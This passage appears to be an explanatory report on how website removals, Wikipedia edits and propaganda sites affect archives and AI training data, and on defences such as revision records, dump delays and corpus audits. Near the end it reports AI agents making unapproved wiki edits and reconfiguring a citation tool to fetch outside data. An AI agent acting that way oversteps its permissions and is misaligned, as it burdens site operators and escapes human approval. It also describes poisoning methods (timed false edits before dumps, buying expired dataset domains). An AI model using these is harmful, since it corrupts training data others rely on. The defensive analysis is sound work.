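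The complaint in the Doctors for America case linked to copies of the missing pages on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection, and the plaintiffs cited an appeals court ruling that accepted such copies as reliable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff’s Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) then used the same copies to argue that the doctors had suffered no real harm because much of the information was still available, and that the contraceptive guidance Liou wanted was "only a click away".

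The strongest argument that the removals did little damage is that a doctor who knew a page's old address could still read the old text on the Wayback Machine. This is partly right, but most readers find pages through search engines or links, and many have never heard of the Wayback Machine. Judge Bates granted the order despite this argument, accepting that the doctors had little time to spare and that losing the pages had taken up some of it.

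An archive also cannot keep information current. A doctor reading a saved copy of January 2025 HIV guidance in 2027 would need another source to find out whether the advice had changed. The court's remedy had the same drawback, since it restored pages to their versions from a fixed date. The problem is worse for datasets. Harvard can copy each new table the day an agency publishes it, but if the CDC stops running a survey, there will be no new tables to copy. The saved Factbook will be useful for geography for decades, but its economic figures will soon be out of date.

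Crawlers can save a page that has its own address, but they usually cannot save every answer an interactive database might give. If nobody saved a page before its removal, only the agency's own backups can bring it back.

### Chatbots and training data

The court filings and the archives' accounts focus on human readers. They do not measure whether the removals changed any training corpus or any chatbot's answers, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how developers collect text.

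A chatbot that searches the web loses a deleted page almost immediately and has to rely on whatever else it finds. Many other medical sources cover a subject such as contraception, but deleting the pages for a survey that only the CDC runs could create a data void like those that lead chatbots to cite Pravda sites. A government can therefore make room for false claims by withdrawing an official source, even if it publishes no false claims itself.

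Deletion has much less effect on pretraining. Developers who combine many Common Crawl releases, as the Olmo 3 team did, still have copies from before the removal, so a page that agency staff deleted in January 2025 could survive in a corpus. If staff put the page back with a few words missing, the new version is more likely to replace the original, because the Olmo 3 team's deduplication kept the latest of several near-identical pages. If a crawler fetched the page again after a court had restored it, the corpus might instead get the original text with the disclaimer attached.

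The Factbook has probably lost little of its influence on existing models. Its text is in the public domain, and other websites had almost three decades to copy it. A crawler that visits the old addresses now finds the same closure notice many times. Deduplication would reduce those notices to a single page, but it would not remove the older country entries, because their text is completely different.

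Developers can also go directly to the archives. The plain text extracted from the 2024 End of Term crawl is 7.27 terabytes, about 0.3% of the whole collection, and the organizers place no restrictions on its use. The *End of Term Web Archive Dataset* entry in Amazon's Registry of Open Data on AWS tags the collection for natural language processing, but the tag does not show that anyone has trained a model on it.

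## Revision records, patrol and archives applied to training data

Archivists can prove that a federal web page changed because every copy they saved has a date. Most of the text in a training corpus has lost its revision history by the time a model is trained on it, and no volunteers check it for bad edits. Developers could give a corpus some of the protection an encyclopedia has, and in a few cases this would take little effort.

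### What plain text leaves out

When an editor saves a page, the wiki software stores:

- the number of the new version and of the one it replaced
- the date and time
- the editor's username or internet address, and any note the editor left
- a hash of the text, the same kind of short code that Harvard's archivists sign
- the complete text of the page

The software can also add tags, for instance to mark an edit that someone later reverted.

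The hashes make reverts easy to find. If a version saved at noon has the same hash as one from 9 a.m., the noon editor undid everything in between. *Collective Phenomena and Non-Finite State Computation in a Human Social System*, a study of editing conflicts, shows such a record for one day of edits to the George W. Bush article in March 2006. Each line has a time, a username, part of a hash and a code for whether the edit was a revert.

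An ordinary dump contains only the latest version of each article, with that version's number, time and editor. When a developer converts the file to plain text, usually only the title and prose remain, without the version details, the footnotes or the banners that warn readers of a dispute over an article's neutrality. Someone reading the article on Wikipedia can see that a claim has no source, or that editors have been fighting over it for a week, but in the training text that claim looks like any other.

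Keeping revision records is feasible. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset built from French Wikipedia, covers 153.6 million versions of 2.7 million articles, an average of 56 per article, and identifies the 5.3% of versions that editors reverted. The Wikimedia Foundation also publishes a monthly table of edits to all its wikis. *Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards* (Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2025 release for all language editions of Wikipedia came to 383 gigabytes, which is small for anyone who processes Common Crawl. A developer with the version number from a dump could look up how old the text was and whether a new account had made the last change.

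Revision records can't show that a statement is true. Some of the falsehoods on Croatian Wikipedia lasted for years because the administrators blocked anyone who objected, so a developer who reasonably trusts long-lasting sentences more could still be misled.

For ordinary web pages, a corpus builder usually knows only the address and the date on which a crawler fetched the text.

### Holding back a bad edit

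The false death toll from the first section shows how a developer could use revision records. Suppose an attacker expects the dump process to reach the article at about 14:20 on June 1 and changes 8,000 to 800 at 13:50. The process copies the article at 14:20, and a patroller reverts the edit at 15:05. Readers could see the false figure for 75 minutes, but the dump will always contain it.

Carlini and colleagues suggested two remedies, one of which is a waiting period. The software would still copy the article at 14:20, but Wikimedia would hold the copy for a day and then apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. On June 2 it would find the 15:05 revert and restore the figure of 8,000. The corrections must come from trusted editors because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete true passages.

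The researchers calculated that giving editors a day instead of five minutes to catch a bad edit would raise the share they revert from 50% to 90%. The estimate is based on edits that somebody reverted, so it leaves out false edits that nobody noticed.

The other remedy is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. If copying takes 24 hours, a false edit that lasts 75 minutes has a 1.25 in 24 chance of getting into the dump, or about 5%. Carlini and colleagues assumed that editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, and estimated that random order would protect 89.5% of articles. This method adds almost no delay, but it depends more on chance. A government that made one 75-minute edit to each of twenty articles could expect about one to get into the dump.

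A developer can also do this without Wikimedia's help. Training often starts weeks after the download, so the developer could check the next month's edit records for reverts and replace the affected articles. This requires only another download and some programming.

A day's delay hardly matters for pretraining, but a chatbot that retrieved day-old articles would miss an election result. One possible compromise is to give chatbots the newest version of most articles and an older version of the few that editors are fighting over. German Wikipedia does something similar for readers. When a newcomer changes a page, visitors usually see the last approved version until an experienced editor checks the new one.

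Both remedies depend on someone noticing the edit. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators. On an edition like the Croatian one before 2020, the trusted editors themselves would have been the problem.

### How Wikipedia's patrol works

Wikipedia has more than 600,000 active users, meaning account holders who have edited in the past 30 days. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that 45% of them work on the English edition. In 2024 Wikipedia received 5.7 edits a second, nearly 40% of them from approved bots. That leaves about 300,000 edits a day that might need checking.

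Before people review edits, a model scores each one for how likely it is to be vandalism or to be reverted. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which describes such a model for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts, explains two uses for the score. Patrollers can start with the most suspicious edits, or software can automatically revert any edit whose score passes a much stricter limit. The model has to be fast because Wikidata receives about 10 edits a second. Its designers also wanted to avoid unfairly targeting new editors.

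How quickly editors respond depends heavily on the language. In the Wikimedia research task *Stats for election-related articles and edits (EU / India)*, Pablo (2025) counted edits rated as low quality in articles related to two 2024 elections.

| Edition | Election | Low-quality edits | Share reverted | Median time to revert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | India | 303 | 82% | 3 minutes |
| Hindi | India | 121 | 69% | 2 hours |
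| Marathi | India | 36 | 64% | 1–2 hours |
| English | EU | 90 | 79% | 1–2 minutes |
| French | EU | 38 | 82% | 1–2 minutes |
| Italian | EU | 29 | 62% | 5–6 minutes |
| Spanish | EU | 94 | 83% | 30 seconds |
| Romanian | EU | 8 | 100% | 25 seconds |

Pablo suggests that the lack of moderation bots on the Hindi, Marathi and Italian editions could explain their slower reverts. Bots reverted 37% of the low-quality edits on the Spanish edition and 75% on the Romanian one, although the Romanian figure is based on only eight edits. But Italian volunteers, who also had no such bots, were more than 20 times as fast as Hindi volunteers, so the number of people watching probably matters at least as much as bots do.

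Low-quality edits are easy to catch. On English Wikipedia's articles about the Indian election, the median time to revert was four to five hours for all reverted edits, compared with three minutes for those rated low quality. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in articles on American politicians during the 2024 presidential election. Editors quickly reverted high-risk edits, while less obvious problems could stay up for a long time. The researchers labeled more than 1,700 edits by hand and found that only about 1% were overt misinformation, and even those relied more on biased language than on false facts. Patrol may therefore be slow to catch Ruwiki's style of rewriting, which changes the wording and leaves most of the facts alone.

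Strict patrol can also drive newcomers away. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) describes earlier research which found that newcomers were less likely to stay after experienced editors reverted their edits, even when the revert was justified. Wikipedia now assigns each newcomer a volunteer mentor, but about a quarter of newcomers' questions get no answer, and an answer raises the share who edit an article in the next two weeks only from about 20% to 22%.

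AI may also be reducing the number of future patrollers. The Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and it blamed generative AI and AI search summaries. Open Future's *Wikimedia the commons and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) argues that search engines and social media gave something back to Wikipedia, whereas AI systems take its content on a huge scale and return little. Most editors presumably began as readers, so fewer visits may lead to fewer editors.

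### Source lists and the Foundation

Wikipedia's editors also judge sources. The English edition keeps a public list of publications that editors have argued about repeatedly, with a rating for each and links to the discussions. Patrollers can remove a citation by pointing to an earlier decision instead of reopening the debate. The ratings seem to make a difference. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) cites research showing that once editors have judged a source unreliable, the median time it stays in articles falls to about a third. NPOV stands for "neutral point of view", Wikipedia's rule on fairness.

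The Wikimedia Foundation acts when volunteers cannot, as it did with its bans on the Chinese and Serbian editions. It has also begun to spend more on protecting editors from governments. Bri and Smallbones (2026) report in *Battle for a soul* that it is enlarging its human rights team. That may help more than better software would, because software can't detect self-censorship.

### Warning signs in small editions

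In 2021, the Foundation's researchers began planning an observatory to spot editions in trouble. *A preliminary approach to knowledge integrity risk assessment in Wikipedia projects* (Aragón and Sáez-Trumper, 2021) lists risks inside an edition, such as problems in its community or content, and risks from outside, such as the political situation and the press in the countries where its editors live. The observatory would track these risks across all editions.

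Denina and colleagues have since built public charts, updated every month, that track measures such as how many newcomers are still editing after 60 days and when each administrator first joined the edition. On German Wikipedia, 142 of the 168 administrators in the chart had started editing by 2010. Kharazian and colleagues found that closed leadership made governance capture more likely, so a chart like this could have drawn attention to the Croatian edition years before 2020. By itself, though, it proves very little, since German Wikipedia has an aging leadership but nobody has shown that a clique controls it.

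The Foundation is also developing Automoderator, a program that reverts bad edits on wikis with few active administrators. Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker, describes two scoring models, one that supports 47 languages and one that doesn't depend on language, so it can work on any edition. Automoderator was using the second model in September 2024. Staff discussed running the program on five to ten very small wikis that get a few edits a day.

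A scoring model would help a neglected edition but could make a captured one worse, because it learns what people tend to revert. If those people are nationalists who delete edits about minority rights, a model trained on their decisions would delete such edits faster. A model trained on many editions would be safer, and outsiders should be able to change its settings.

### Patrolling a corpus

Nobody can watch every page that enters Common Crawl, but researchers can audit each monthly release. An audit like the one by DFRLab has four steps:

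1. Start from a list of known influence sites. CheckFirst maintains one for the Pravda network, called the Pravda Dashboard, with help from DFRLab.
2. Look up each domain in the archive's index and count the pages in every release.
3. Open a sample of the pages, since some may be empty. The Glassbridge copies held no articles because the sites load them through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.
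4. Run a memorisation test on some of the articles.

Auditors can also use the sites' sitemaps, which list their pages for crawlers. The main English-language Pravda site publishes one, and DFRLab found that the number of pages on the site was growing much faster than the number in the archive. Developers could run the same audit on their filtered corpora, where the results would be more informative.

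A list of domains catches only sites that somebody has already identified. A leak revealed the Social Design Agency's Armenian wikis after they had gone online. Official Chinese wording is even harder to find with such a list, because much of it appears on ordinary websites. An auditor therefore needs to search for the wording as well as the domains, as Waight and colleagues did.

Carlini and colleagues considered trusting something only if it appears on many different websites, a rule that requires no list. They were thinking of image captions, and they noted that an attacker would then need many more sites. The Pravda network already has nearly 300, so the rule would work only if developers could tell whether the sites were independent, for example by checking whether they share a server or publish the same article within minutes of each other.

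Developers can also patrol the finished model by asking it the same political questions in several languages. If its answers about a government are much more favorable in that government's language than in English, developers should inspect the training text in that language. The results of Waight and colleagues suggest that this test would work for China and probably for other countries without a free press. It should include summaries and essays as well as direct questions, because Tian and Rizoiu's models could pass a factual test and still show the effects of planted text elsewhere. A bad result comes after the company has paid for the training run, but the company can still do corrective training or remove a source before the next run.

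### Unapproved edits by AI agents

Patrollers have recently had to deal with AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions online with little supervision. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits to its wikis by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves them, but nobody had asked for approval for these agents.

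The edits did not change what ordinary readers see. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's statement that almost all were "testing edits in 'sandbox' areas of the wiki", pages where people practice. A few changed a citation tool's settings. The Foundation thinks the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to do the same with Etherpad, a note-taking service the Foundation hosts.

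The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikidata service in May. The Foundation found no sign that the agents had stolen information or used its sites to coordinate. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, according to Greig's (2026) report for The Record, *Wikimedia Foundation*.

The edits were not an attempt to rewrite an encyclopedia, and the revision records worked well enough for the Foundation to publish a list of them. But finding the edits and linking them to a company took a special investigation, and the Foundation said it was concerned about how difficult this had been. It also warned that agents could make misleading edits on a large scale. A revision history identifies an account, but one operator could run thousands of agents under different names, which would be a much larger version of the problem with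 the Croatian group's fake accounts.

Volunteers had already banned an AI agent earlier in 2026. Gizmodo reported that its owner called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who was running it. Editors can question a known owner, but the operator of a government's agent would be unlikely to speak publicly.

### Dated copies and limits on crawling

Common Crawl's monthly releases are an archive of the web as well as a source of training data. A developer with several releases can compare copies of the same address and list the sentences that have disappeared. One missing sentence means little, but if the same word disappears from hundreds of pages on a ministry's website within a week, somebody probably ordered the removal. Such a comparison would clearly show removals like those from American health websites in 2025.

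Deciding which copy to train on is harder. Keeping the latest, as the Olmo 3 developers did, captures corrections but also any rewriting by a government. Keeping the earliest would preserve text that a government later cut, but also mistakes that publishers have since fixed. A reasonable rule would be to keep the latest copy by default and have a person review sites where many pages lost similar passages at once.

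A dataset can also be just a list of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the content anew. Carlini and colleagues showed that this is risky for image datasets because domain names expire, and whoever buys one can put anything at the old address. For $60, the researchers could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. They looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

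Their remedy was to publish a hash of each file with its address, so that a download program could reject anything that had changed. Six of the ten datasets they examined adopted it. But this check also rejects files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Web text changes even more often, so storing dated copies of the pages would be better.

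Archives are finding it harder to collect such copies. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to state which pages crawlers may visit. Compliance is voluntary, but many publishers now also block AI crawlers by technical means. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. The next month, Reddit said it would bar the Internet Archive from most of its pages because AI companies had been taking Reddit's content from the Archive's Wayback Machine.

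Site owners have good reasons to restrict crawlers. The Wikimedia Foundation reported that bots have increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024, which it has to pay for. Still, the restrictions could increase the share of propaganda in both archives and corpora. A newspaper that pays reporters has a reason to keep crawlers out, while the operators of the Pravda sites publish sitemaps that make crawling easy. As reliable publishers withdraw, a larger share of open text comes from people who want it crawled.

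### Disclosing the sources

Outsiders can audit a public crawl, but they usually don't know what a company took from it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released earlier.

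The template covers public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic text. A company must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by the amount of content collected. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. A company that crawled 20 million domains would list two million, and anyone, including CheckFirst, could search that list for Pravda sites. A site with 40,000 pages might well be on it, but one with a few dozen would not.

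A company that used Common Crawl instead of its own crawler could probably just name the dataset, which reveals almost nothing about what remained after filtering. The summary also doesn't have to state how many times the company repeated a source. A reader could learn that a model trained on Wikipedia, but not whether the developers included it once or five times, or which month's dump they used.

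California has required developers to publish a general description of their training data since January 2026. China's standard calls for more detailed source records than California's rule does, but the public never sees them.

Companies object that detailed lists would help their competitors and invite copyright lawsuits. Full disclosure also carries a security risk. The attack on expired domains worked because the datasets' makers had published every address, so an attacker knew which domains to buy. Publishing the list after training, with hashes of the pages, would remove most of that risk for the model already trained, but an attacker could still use the list to guess what the company will collect next.

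### Who decides what is reliable

All of these defences need somebody to decide which editors to trust and which websites to exclude, and that person can abuse the power. China's rules for screening training data are the clearest example. A company there checks its sources against a list of unacceptable content, which includes harm to the "national image". From the outside, its software might look much like a filter against propaganda.

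The criteria for exclusion therefore matter more than the software. CheckFirst and DFRLab can point to shared ownership and mass republication when they attribute a site to the Pravda network, and even someone who agrees with the Russian government could check that evidence, whereas a list of sites with unacceptable opinions would give critics nothing to check. Publishing the reasons for each addition and the date it was made would also make a slanted list easier to notice, as it does for Wikipedia's source ratings. Developers could also train two small models, one with a disputed source and one without, and publish the difference.

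Excluding a source can also remove useful information. RT publishes falsehoods about the war in Ukraine, but it is good evidence of what the Russian government wants people to believe. A model that had never seen such text might be worse at recognizing it. For well-documented propaganda, labeling the publisher could be more useful than deleting the text, though nobody seems to have shown that labels prevent a model from absorbing the slant.

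Critics of Wikipedia argue that its community has already abused this power. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site in 2001 and left the next year, has for years accused it of left-wing and establishment bias. In 2025 he published nine proposals for reform, including abolishing the blacklists of sources, allowing competing articles on the same subject and naming the most powerful editors. The House Oversight Committee (2025) added official pressure in August 2025, when it wrote to the Foundation and cited both an Anti-Defamation League report on anti-Israel and anti-Jewish bias and DFRLab's work on pro-Kremlin rewriting.

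The critics have some evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Musk calls Wikipedia ‘broken’ after page resurfaces defining Trump as ‘fascist’* reports that two editors had made 91.2% of the edits to an article on Donald Trump and fascism. Many good articles also have one or two main authors, so the figure doesn't prove that this one was unfair. A critic could calculate the figure because the article's revision history is public, but nobody could do the same for a company's training corpus.

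*Editorial Bias in Crowd-Sourced Political Information* (2015) reports an experiment in which researchers added positive and negative facts, with citations, to the Wikipedia articles of American senators. Editors removed the negative facts more often and more quickly, but only for senators still in office. This bias deprived readers of accurate information, but it favors sitting politicians, whereas Sanger describes a left-wing slant. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* cites a study that found that English Wikipedia's bias on American politics steadily decreased over its first ten years, as editors wrote more articles and filled gaps. That finding is old, and it doesn't show that the bias reached zero.

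Sanger's proposal to name powerful editors would make them more accountable, but it would also help governments find them. Saudi Arabia imprisoned two Arabic Wikipedia administrators, and a law against "undesirable" organizations could soon put Russian editors at risk. The Foundation could instead verify administrators' identities privately, but administrators would then have to trust it to keep the information safe.

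Competing articles might work well for human readers, who could compare two clearly labeled accounts of the same war, but they would work less well as training data. Training doesn't involve checking the evidence in one encyclopedia against another, and the version with more copies in the corpus will usually have more influence. Ruwiki is already a competing encyclopedia, and its editors copied most of its text for free. A developer who included every viewpoint without deciding how much of each to use would leave that decision to whoever could copy the most text.
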